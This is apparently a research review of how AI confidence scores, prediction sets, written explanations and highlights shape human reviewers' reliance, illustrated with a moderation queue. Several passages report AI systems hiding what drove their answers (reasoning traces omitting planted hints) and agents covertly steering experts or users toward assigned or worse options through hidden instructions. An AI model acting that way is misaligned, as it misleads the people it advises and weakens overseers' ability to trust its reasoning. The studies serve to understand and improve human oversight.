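Much of the case for showing a number comes from an older experiment, reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020). In it, 72 people used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered first and then chose between their own prediction and the AI's. Half of them also saw the AI's confidence, worded as "correct N times out of 10" on similar people. This group switched to the AI's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the others switched about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Switching more often at high confidence was the right response because the model's probabilities matched its real accuracy very well.

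However, final accuracy didn't improve. The AI was right 75% of the time and unaided people 65%. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, who did no better than the AI even where its confidence was low. Seeing low confidence gave people a reason to doubt the AI's answer, but they had no better one to replace it with.

A second experiment replaced the confidence message with a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. The rate of switching stayed level, as it had with no information. This is the source of the finding that confidence helps people calibrate their trust and explanations do not, but only nine people saw the charts. The experiment also can't be used to estimate review time, because there was a ten-second countdown before every answer.

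More recent support comes from the meal-planning experiment for people with diabetes, which Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) report in *Engaging with AI*. They gave six groups of 18 people different aids:

- a written explanation
- a visual explanation
- the AI's confidence alongside the participant's own
- a place to enter one's own confidence
- questions posed by the AI
- a chart of past performance

Participants answered 20 questions alone, then with the AI's answer, then with both the AI's answer and their group's aid. Accuracy rose in the group that saw confidence levels (p = 0.004), while trust ratings barely changed. The researchers' index of how much information a display contains was 0.60 for confidence levels and 1.52 for written explanations, so accuracy rose even with a less informative display. But the tests appear to compare each group with its own earlier answers, not with the other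 groups, so some of the gain may have come from the AI's answer or from another attempt at the question. The paper also confuses written and visual explanations in places, which makes its ranking of the six aids hard to use.

Confidence scores had much less influence on skilled people under pressure. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in 24 matches with 16 AI systems. Each team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, then chose a final answer. Confidence did not strongly predict whether teams switched. When teams revised an answer, they cited the confidence score in 2.2% of cases and were right in 52.3% of those. They cited agreement between the AI systems in 54.8% of cases and were right in all of those.

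Players in one study were asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, and they correctly answered nitrogen. One AI system agreed with 87% confidence, and another answered carbon with 93%. A team that followed the higher number would have given up a right answer. Different people built the systems, so their scores were not on the same scale. When players and AI disagreed, picking the answer by the AI's confidence did little better than chance, at 52.3%. The study only observed play, and that figure probably comes from a few dozen decisions, but ignoring these scores was reasonable. A review screen that combines outputs from several models has the same problem unless the developer puts the scores on a common scale.

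*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 192 people answered hard medical questions with an AI that was wrong half the time. One group saw a single uncertainty score, the model's own percentage estimate, as a red bar. The bar did not significantly change agreement with the AI (66% with the bar, 67% without), accuracy (62% with, 66% without) or time taken. However, people who saw the bar reported searching the web for 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones, a difference that was not clear without the bar.

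Showing people a well-calibrated confidence score changed their behaviour in a 2020 experiment. A 2026 experiment found almost no effect from showing a confidence score that a language model reported for itself. Calibration is a plausible reason for the difference, though the tasks also differed. Neither experiment found an accuracy gain.

### Colour on single words, and uncertainty in sentences

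Another group in the medical experiment saw the answer with each word shaded by its token probability, with darker red meaning less certain. This group agreed with the AI 73% of the time, against 67% without shading. They agreed more often both when the AI was right (89% against 83%) and when it was wrong (57% against 52%). Perhaps the unshaded words looked as if they had been checked. Token probability also depends on wording, so a word can be red because the model had several good synonyms to choose from.

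The researchers gave a third group a diagram of the argument with an uncertainty score on each step. This group agreed with the AI about as often as people without scores, but opened fewer links and made fewer web searches. The more detailed scores drew attention away from outside evidence and did not measurably help anyone catch errors.

The other alternative to a number is a sentence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) picks the phrase that fits the model's confidence, using a meta-analysis of the probabilities people attach to 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". Without this step, a hedge may mean little. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that phrases such as "I think" and "probably" don't reliably reflect a model's internal confidence.

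*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which the hedge "I'm not sure" led people to check more and rely less on wrong answers. An impersonal hedge such as "there is an uncertainty, but" worked less well than one in the first person, according to Villavicencio and colleagues.

In a trial with 210 people, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared several kinds of AI message about placements on a board. People rated the chance that the AI was right at 78 out of 100 with generic messages, 56 with hedged messages and 62 with the model's own hedges. In another condition they could see the board, and their rating fell to 54, although the AI seemed almost as confident as before. Seeing the evidence lowered their belief about as much as a hedge did. Unlike a hedge, which only signals a possible error, the evidence can also show a reviewer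 what is wrong.

### Short lists of plausible answers

The screen can list all the answers the system rates as plausible, instead of attaching a number to one answer, with a longer list when the system is less sure. Conformal prediction chooses the list's length so that the list contains the right answer at a rate set in advance, such as 90%. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure, which needs a sample of items with known answers.

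Suppose a platform has 99 posts that experts have already labelled. It scores each post as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label, so a high score means the model was far off. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Say this score is 0.85. For each new post, the screen then lists every label with a score below 0.85, which means a probability above 15%. If the model gives the football post 82% for "threat of violence", 16% for "sports banter" and 2% for "harassment", the moderator sees the first two. From "sports banter", the moderator can work out what to look for in the post, which is not possible from "82%" alone. If the only possible labels are keep and remove, the moderator learns no more from a list of both than from an amber stripe.

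The 90% is an average over all items and may not hold for a particular group, such as the difficult ones. It also holds only if new items resemble the labelled sample. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) adds that with a small sample, a hospital's actual rate can fall well short of the target, even though the theory holds for samples of any size.

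Experiments on how people use the lists have given mixed results. In 2022, *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* found similar accuracy with a list and with a single answer, although people rated the lists as more useful and trusted the model more. Cresswell and colleagues compared conformal lists with fixed lists of three answers and with no help, in three tasks with 50 people in each condition. People were most accurate with the conformal lists in every task. When naming the emotion in an online comment, they were right 59% of the time, against 55% with fixed lists. But the model's top answer was right 67% of the time, so people would have done better to accept it every time. The lists clearly saved time only in labelling names in sentences, and people without help were fastest at naming emotions.

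*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), with 600 participants, found that conformal lists lowered accuracy compared with fixed lists on ordinary images but raised it on images unlike those the model was trained on. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) offers a reason for such mixed results, which is that the theory covers how to build the list but not how a person can best use it. Conformal lists look most promising for review queues with many possible labels and frequent unfamiliar items.

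### Two bands and the errors in the safe one

Most queues will probably use something simpler, such as a green and an amber stripe. The next table divides the invented queue from earlier (1,000 items, 50 errors) into two bands. The last column assumes that a careful check takes 14 extra seconds and finds every error.

| Invented queue | Items | Errors | Share right | Extra checking time | Time per error found |
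|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 900 | 18 | 98% | 3 h 30 min | 700 seconds |
| Low confidence | 100 | 32 | 68% | 23 min | 44 seconds |

This is a good signal, since the low band contains a tenth of the items and almost two-thirds of the errors. But a reviewer who checks only that band will miss the other 18 errors, so their catch rate can't exceed 64%, however skilled they are. Skipping the high band is still reasonable if finding an error there takes 700 seconds and missing one adds only 300 seconds of later work. Reviewers will miss the same errors if the signal is used to decide which items show more detail and they check only those items.

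The 18 errors in the high band are also hard to override when the reviewer does notice something odd. Suppose that 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones look odd to the reviewer in both bands. In the low band, about 19 errors and 3 right outputs look odd, so an odd-looking output is wrong 85% of the time. In the high band, about 11 errors and 44 right outputs look odd, so an odd-looking output is wrong only 20% of the time. Overriding on suspicion alone would therefore usually be correct in the low band but a mistake in the high band. The reviewer needs a fact, like the match fixtures in the football case, and a confidence signal doesn't supply one.

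An AI's high confidence can also make reviewers more confident in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 participants rated their confidence in their decisions at an average of about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Whether the AI was right affected their confidence less.

Suppose the posts change and the signal stops working. The system still marks 900 items high and 100 low, but 45 of the 50 errors are in the high band and 5 in the low one. A reviewer who checks the 100 low items catches at most 5 errors. Without any signal, the reviewer could have checked the 78 or so items that looked odd and caught up to 30. The signal is now worse than none because it directs checks away from the errors. While the signal still worked, checking the low band and the odd-looking items in the high band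 would have caught up to 43 errors in about 155 checks. A reviewer who keeps checking odd-looking items despite a green stripe therefore catches more errors while the signal works and misses far fewer if it fails.

Reviewers are unlikely to notice when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Their overreliance, by the study's measure, was 41%, compared with 28% in the calibrated group. The AI's help raised accuracy by 12 percentage points in the calibrated group, but by only about 7 in the other two. Every group saw a confidence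 figure, so the experiment doesn't show whether a badly calibrated figure is worse than none.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave feedback after each practice task. About three-quarters then recognised the problem. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions from the overconfident AI but also rejected more right ones, and overall accuracy did not improve. A warning on the screen is therefore a weak substitute for correcting the numbers before reviewers see them. To correct them, somebody must also check a random sample of the high band, because overrides from a reviewer who looks only at the low band give no information about errors in the other 900 items.

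## Showing the AI's reasoning as text

The AI's written reasoning is an obvious place for facts that a confidence signal leaves out, such as the match fixtures in the football case. Reviewers can't judge how far to rely on that reasoning without knowing something about how the text was produced, and screens rarely show this.

### Justifications, traces and summaries

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on what came before it. Reasons written after a verdict therefore can't have contributed to it and are only a justification. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, descriptions of secondary-school students and asked for "pass" or "fail" first and an explanation second. Three versions of the instruction asked for a plain, a persuasive and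 an extremely persuasive explanation. The verdict was the same under all three for 55 of 58 students, so a more forceful explanation didn't mean the model had a stronger case.

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working toward its answer. It can change the answer because later tokens depend on it. Traces can run to thousands of words and include abandoned attempts, so many products show a model-written summary of the trace instead. The summary may leave out the part a reviewer needs. In the football case, the model might consider the fixtures and dismiss them in one sentence of the trace, and the summary might keep only the threat, the target and the date.

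A promise to show the "complete reasoning" is therefore ambiguous, since it can mean every word the model wrote or everything that influenced the verdict. The second meaning concerns faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the AI output. An explanation's length is a poor guide to its faithfulness. In the nurse-scheduling tool that Rollwagen and colleagues tested, a rule-based program looks for shift changes that lower a penalty for staffing gaps and rule violations. The reason on screen, such as "reduction of overstaffing", names the part of the penalty that the change lowers most. Those three words are faithful, though incomplete, because the program takes them from the same score that produced the suggestion. A language model's 170 words on the football post are not guaranteed to be faithful.

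### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test whether a reasoning trace is faithful by planting an influence and checking whether the trace mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful trace would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. The unfaithful traces were longer on average than the faithful ones.

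METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, followed this up in August 2025 with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, which used hints that took several steps to decode. The traces nearly always showed the model working through these hints. A model can act on a simple hint such as "the professor favours C" without mentioning it, but it has to work out a complicated one in writing. Both studies used models that are now old, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

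Most influences in a review queue are simple, such as the number of complaints or an earlier moderator's label. In a hypothetical case, the AI classes the football post as a threat mainly because 40 supporters of the other club reported it, but discusses only the wording in its reasoning. A moderator who studies the wording is then checking a reason that had little effect on the verdict.

Faithfulness may matter less for a single override than it seems to, because whether a post is a threat depends on the post, not on how the AI reached its verdict. If the text includes the false claim that the account has no connection with sport, the moderator can spot the error and override the verdict, even if the claim didn't influence it. Faithfulness matters more to the people who maintain the system. If complaints distort hundreds of verdicts and the AI gives a different plausible reason for each,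 nobody will find the common cause by reading the reasons one at a time. And because the text may not be faithful, its failure to mention a problem gives reviewers only weak evidence that there is none.

### More confidence without more accuracy

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation by showing them one at a time. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing and eight candidates to fill it. The students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. They earned 10 shekels for each correct puzzle and knew the AI's past accuracy was about 76%.

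| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they read its explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy further. On puzzles that the AI got wrong, they were right 34% of the time both before and after the explanation, so it didn't help them find the errors.

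The rise in confidence was statistically clear but small, and the text may not account for all of it. The figures combine two halves of the session, one in which the explanation was a paragraph by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one in which it was a heatmap from a different model. Everyone also saw the explanation last, and a third look at a puzzle might raise confidence regardless of what is shown.

A second experiment used the same kind of puzzle with 100 students in five groups of 20. The AI was wrong on 4 of the 10 puzzles. Students who saw a written explanation corrected 16% of the AI's errors, while those who saw its probability for each candidate corrected 38%. With groups this small, the differences between displays fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

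The third experiment's results suggest the opposite. Another 80 students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, again with an AI that was wrong on four.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
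| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

A correction here means rejecting the AI's answer and choosing the right one, which is a stricter measure than the catch rate. The language model's text reduced both kinds of mistake, and people did better than the AI's own 60% only when they had it. This is the best result for running text in any of these experiments, but the students still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

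Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems. A reader can compare each step of a written argument with the passage it is about, but has to picture the shapes to follow a sentence about rotating them. However, the explanations in the two tasks also came from different models (ChatGPT-5 wrote those for the logic questions), so the experiments can't isolate the cause. The expert explanations were also verbal but helped much less. The AI's probabilities helped little on the logic questions because they were often very high even when its answer was wrong.

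The results on the logic questions are somewhat encouraging for review queues, because a moderator deciding whether a policy covers a post does something similar to a student deciding whether a conclusion follows from a passage. But the students had ten questions and were paid for each right answer, so they had more reason to read than reviewers in most queues do.

### Text written to persuade

Marusich and colleagues tested their plain and persuasive justifications on 320 people recruited online. Half predicted whether students would pass a course, and half predicted whether people earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts and the AI's prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation in one of the three styles. The AI was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the task and the instruction.

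People followed the AI more often with a plain explanation than with the verdict alone, but their accuracy didn't change measurably in any group. In an exploratory analysis, much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, which may explain why accuracy didn't improve. With the verdict alone, people showed some ability to tell good predictions from bad ones, and the explanations seem to have weakened it. People relied on the AI less with the most extreme style of explanation than with the plain one, perhaps because they found it overdone.

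People also took longest to decide with the extreme style, although the times varied a great deal. Timing started only after the whole explanation had appeared, so these times exclude the wait for the text. Words appeared one by one, with pauses averaging about 63 milliseconds, and the answer buttons stayed hidden until the end. At that rate, a hypothetical 100-word explanation would take about 6 seconds to appear, which adds up to about 1 hour 44 minutes over a queue of 1,000 items. Marusich and colleagues added the effect to discourage skipping and to imitate a chatbot, but a review screen doesn't need to imitate a chatbot.

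The tasks help explain why reading the explanations did so little good. A student's absences, study hours and past failures are already in the table, so the explanation can only offer a way of weighing them, and no single fact proves the prediction wrong. In the logic questions, by contrast, a reader could find a step that didn't follow. Participants in the persuasion experiment also found out after each case whether they had been right, which reviewers rarely do, but they still didn't learn to discount the wrong explanations.

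### Reading time taken from the evidence

Text can also draw reviewers away from the item itself, as the gaze shares in the nurse-scheduling study suggested. When the advice included reasons, staff looked at the advice panel for an average of 42 seconds instead of 28, and at the shift plan for 104 seconds instead of 124. Average total viewing time across the panels was about 162 seconds with or without reasons, because staff spent less time on the plan when reasons were shown. The changes in seconds for each panel varied too much between people to be reliable on their own.

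Participants' confidence hardly differed, at 5.75 out of 7 with reasons and 5.69 without. In interviews, eleven of the 16 described the reasons as useful, and a few hadn't noticed them at all. The reasons may have saved people effort, but Rollwagen and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that they worked as reassurance, like the empty explanations that raised trust in a recommender system. The reasons in this tool were short and faithful, but that wasn't enough to keep people looking at the evidence, and it is unknown whether this did harm.

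### Fifty analysts and an agent with assigned preferences

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a trial at Anthropic that tested whether experience protects people from a fluent argument. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of estimating an intervention's effect, had about an hour to analyse data with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. The analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%.

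Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the decisions on the way to that estimate:

- whether to measure productivity as yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare changes over time or adjust for differences in level between farms
- whether to estimate the effect for enrolled farms or for the whole membership
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more

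A competent analyst could defend either option in each case. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision, and for the final recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent which side to take, but also required it to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and give way if the data clearly contradicted its position. No analyst guessed that the agent's preferences had been assigned.

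On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if the agent had had no influence. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. In 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a side. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

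The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on the four earlier analytical decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A reviewer who examines only the final output of such an analysis would miss the earlier decisions that shaped it.

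Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Similarly, in the hint tests on language models, a model switched to the suggested answer and justified it without mentioning the suggestion. Someone asked to defend a method will naturally describe its merits rather than where they first heard of them, but a reviewer's typed reason is still poor evidence of independent judgement if the AI's reasoning was on the screen.

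These results show deference, but none of the 86% counts as overreliance as defined for a review queue, because neither option was wrong. The agent may well have improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 minutes without it. But the comparison group was 11 analysts who had chosen to work without AI, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the two groups of analysts.

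The trial also can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the recommendation, because the agent always argued for its side. Some analysts may have been convinced, and others may have accepted the recommendation to save time. The trial used one task with synthetic data, in a field new to the participants, and nearly a third of them had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started.

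Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) frames the trial around whether experts still make the decisions that matter. Outside the laboratory, no coin flip assigns the agent a side, but it still favors some options over others. In test runs without assigned sides, it chose the same five options 91% of the time. If many teams use the same agent, they may agree with one another only because they got the same advice.

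Deferring to an AI leads to error when it recommends a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people made financial or emotional decisions with four options, one of them designed to be best. Two of the three AI advisers secretly aimed to promote a worse option. They multiplied the odds that people preferred an inferior option by about 5 to 8, yet in the financial decisions 87% of people called one of them helpful and 79% said the same of the other. These advisers were set up to mislead, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to an honest system that makes mistakes. The helpfulness ratings are more worrying, because an employer might use similar ratings to judge a review tool.

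Expertise offers some protection when there are errors to find. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) studied 20 professionals who used a data-science agent on a hiring test. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted completing less of the test so they could break the task into parts and check the output. In the Anthropic trial, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence, possibly because the analysts were checking for mistakes and a defensible choice doesn't contain any.

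### What text can do that a number can't

The experiments mostly concern text read before a decision, but the text is also useful afterwards. If the football club appeals, a second moderator who finds only "82%" in the file has to start again, while one who finds "named target, specific date, threat to burn" can check each ground and discover that the date is a match day. This works even if nobody read the text when making the original decision. In an invented queue of 1,000 items with 10 appeals, reading 170 words on each appealed item takes about 7 minutes in total, compared with more than 11 hours for all 1,000.

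Text that misrepresents how the AI reached its output can still be used in an appeal, because the appeal depends on whether the stated grounds are valid. It is less useful for finding out why the system keeps making the same mistake. The record should also keep the AI's text separate from the reviewer's own reason, since the analysts' justifications show how easily reviewers adopt the AI's reasoning as their own. KIberblick advises recording which alternatives the agent proposed and which ones the person examined.

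When a reviewer is deciding whether to override the AI, text is most useful if it contains a claim the reviewer can check. For example, a reviewer can refute "No match against Harbour Lane this Saturday" by glancing at the fixtures, but can't check "The tone is menacing" that way. Of the properties that make text useful, checkability has the best support. People corrected more errors when they could compare an argument with the passage, and also when they could see the AI's path cross a wall in the earlier maze experiments. The evidence from the logic questions is indirect, though, because Cohen and colleagues didn't vary how checkable the explanations were.

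Evidence for stating weaknesses is more mixed. Hedged answers made people check more in some earlier experiments, but a general warning can also unsettle reviewers without helping them. When Rollwagen and colleagues added shaded bands of uncertainty to staffing forecasts, confidence fell from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7 and performance on questions about the forecasts didn't clearly improve. Many staff identified the most uncertain day by a band's highest point instead of its width, and a written note on how to read the bands didn't correct this. One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" A sentence such as "did not check who Harbour Lane is" at least gives the moderator something specific to check. This form is promising, but it depends on the model detecting the gap, and a model that leaves a hint out of its reasoning may leave out a weakness too.

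Third, it is useful for the text to include a reason against the verdict. In the analyst trial, the agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option, and the authors suggest that agents should give the best case for each. Turner would put this in the agent's standing instructions. The trial didn't test the idea, but an older experiment tested something similar. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023), Si and colleagues had 80 people check factual claims with explanations from ChatGPT. Showing people a case for and a case against each claim reduced overreliance on ChatGPT, but they did no better than people who used search results.

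Two full arguments also double the reading. A single line may keep most of the benefit. "Against: account mostly posts match fixtures" is six words long and includes the fact that appeared only in the fourth sentence of the full reasoning. At 250 words a minute, reading a line of that length for each item would add 24 minutes to a hypothetical queue of 1,000 items. But a language model can write a plausible objection to almost anything, including the 950 correct outputs in that queue. If objections to correct outputs sound as convincing as objections to wrong ones, the line will increase underreliance without raising the catch rate. An objection that names a fact in the item is safer because the reviewer can check it.

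## Marking the evidence inside the item under review

When an objection names a fact in the item, the reviewer still has to find that fact. The system can save them the search by showing its reason on the item itself. It can tag phrases in a post, outline a region of a scan, highlight doubtful code, or set each claim in a summary beside the source line it came from. These marks are structured explanations, which give a reason as short labelled parts tied to the item rather than as running text. On the football post, the screen might tag "Harbour Lane" as the target and "burn you to the ground" as the threat. The labels add only a few words, and the moderator sees them while reading the post.

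To check a reason given in prose, a reviewer reads it, remembers the claim, searches the item for the relevant passage and compares the two. Marking the passage removes the search. Suppose an AI system flags a 40-line invoice for charging delivery twice. A clerk who scans from the top at half a second a line will reach the second charge after about 27 lines on average, or 14 seconds. If the screen marks both lines, the clerk can read them in one second and see that the deliveries went to different towns, so there are grounds to override the flag.

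The mark saves time only on checking the claim the AI made. To make sure nothing else is wrong with the invoice, the clerk still has to read all 40 lines, which takes 20 seconds with or without marks. A mark always makes the stated reason quicker to check, but it raises the catch rate only if the reviewer can see the error at the marked spot.

### Twenty-five moderators at Snapchat

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant test for a moderation queue, an experiment with 25 professional moderators from Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 written posts, 800 on each of three displays. One display showed only the post. Another added a general policy paragraph describing the rule the post supposedly broke. The third coloured phrases in the post and included a legend that labelled the colours with terms such as "target" and "dehumanizing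 comparison".

The order of the displays varied between moderators, and each block of 800 posts appeared equally often on each display. The posts came from a public collection in which people had already tagged the phrases by hand. Calabrese and colleagues used these tags because the best published model scored only 53% on a standard measure of tagging quality. They also deliberately included errors on the displays with explanations, where 80% of the posts broke the policy and had a correct explanation, 10% broke it but had a wrong explanation, and 10% didn't break it.

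| Compared with the post alone | Policy paragraph | Tagged phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Change in time per post | +0.02 s (± 0.32) | −1.34 s (± 0.32) |
| Moderators who were faster | 20% | 36% |
| Moderators with no clear change | 52% | 52% |
| Moderators who were slower | 28% | 12% |
| Said they used it consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Said they used it only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Said they ignored it | 12% | 8% |

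Moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average, so the tags saved 7.4% of that time. Over 1,000 such posts, that would be 22 minutes out of about five hours. The saving is small partly because moderators still had to read the post. In the survey afterwards, 84% preferred the tags to the other displays, but some said they still needed the whole post to understand a tagged phrase in context. The policy paragraph saved no time, presumably because experienced moderators already know the policy.

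Neither display measurably changed accuracy, even on the posts with wrong explanations. The closest test of the catch rate is the posts that didn't break the policy, where the right decision was to override the AI. Tags made moderators faster but didn't clearly change how often they caught the AI's errors on those posts. Accuracy is also a shaky measure in this experiment because it compares moderators' decisions with crowd workers' labels, although platforms normally treat moderators' decisions as the standard.

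All three moderators who were slower with tags had seen that display first. Nearly half of the 25 said the posts differed from their usual work, so they may have needed time to adjust. Each display came first about equally often, so adjustment probably doesn't explain the average gain. The larger limitation is that people made the tags, and most were correct. Current models should tag better than the one Calabrese and colleagues rejected, but tags poorer than those in the study could erase the 1.34-second gain or even make moderators slower.

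### Explanations that cite the item

A written explanation can work partly like a mark if it cites words from the item. In the quiz matches that Gor and colleagues studied, explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. In one case, an AI system gave the same answer as the players with 95% confidence, and another gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players trusted the second system's citation more because it came from the question itself, so they switched to that system's answer, which was right.

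The result is observational, so the citations may not have caused the better decisions. AI systems that cite clues may be better at answering questions, or may cite clues mainly on easier ones. Teams named an explanation as the basis for only 4.4% of their revised answers.

People can also trust a citation for the wrong reason. Gor and colleagues tested which of 57 features of the explanations predicted that the AI was right, and which predicted that a team would choose its answer. The presence of quotes predicted the team's choice with 70% accuracy. Better predictors of correctness were whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76%) and whether it reasoned coherently (72%), as rated by a language model. Only grounding in evidence was among the six best predictors of both correctness and the team's choice. A program can easily confirm that quoted words appear in the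 item, but the reviewer still has to judge whether they support the verdict.

### Highlighting doubtful code

Marks could be especially useful in code review, where one change may span many files and most of its lines may be fine. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that AI coding tools present every part of a change with the same confidence, so reviewers have no way to focus on the riskier parts. Labelling the code as AI-written doesn't help much. In the eye-tracking experiment *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), software engineers looked longer at code labelled this way but did not review it more thoroughly.

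*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing what to highlight. Thirty programmers each corrected three short programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI model, with up to ten minutes for each. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and one had highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit. To identify the likely edits, the researchers had asked other programmers to fix the same programs and noted what at least four out of six of them changed.

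| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Same tokens changed without highlights | – | 23% | 47% |

Programmers were clearly faster with likely edits highlighted than with low-probability tokens highlighted. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.066), and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit may have hidden larger effects, since 70% of programmers ran out of time in each of the other two conditions, compared with 44% when likely edits were highlighted.

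The low-probability highlights had the same weakness as the red shading on medical answers. They often fell on correct code, such as variable names, and one programmer dismissed them as noise. Even the better highlights didn't explain what was wrong. Another programmer said of a highlighted part, "I do not know if I need to delete it."

The likely-edit highlights were close to ideal because they came from people who had already fixed the same programs. A working tool has to predict the edits. *R-U-SURE?* (2023) predicted them better than simple cut-offs on token probability did. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) estimated the probability that each line would need editing. They tested programs written by GPT-4o and a smaller model, then had stronger models repair the failures with as few changes as possible, in one case changing only a comparison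 sign. The repairs showed which lines had been wrong, and the researchers used them to train probes, small add-ons that make predictions from a language model's internal state.

They measured the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the line needed an edit, 0 if not). The skill score compares this with a method that gives every line the same average probability:

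skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the predictions / Brier score of the average)

A skill score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than giving every line the average probability. The probes scored about 0.2. For example, if 10% of a program's lines need editing, giving every line a probability of 10% has a Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and a skill score of 0.2 lowers it to 0.072. The probes therefore provide some information about where to look, but far less than the human edits did. They can run on a small model while assessing code from a much larger one, which would keep the cost down. Gros and Devanbu didn't test whether programmers work better with these predictions.

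### Marked regions in images

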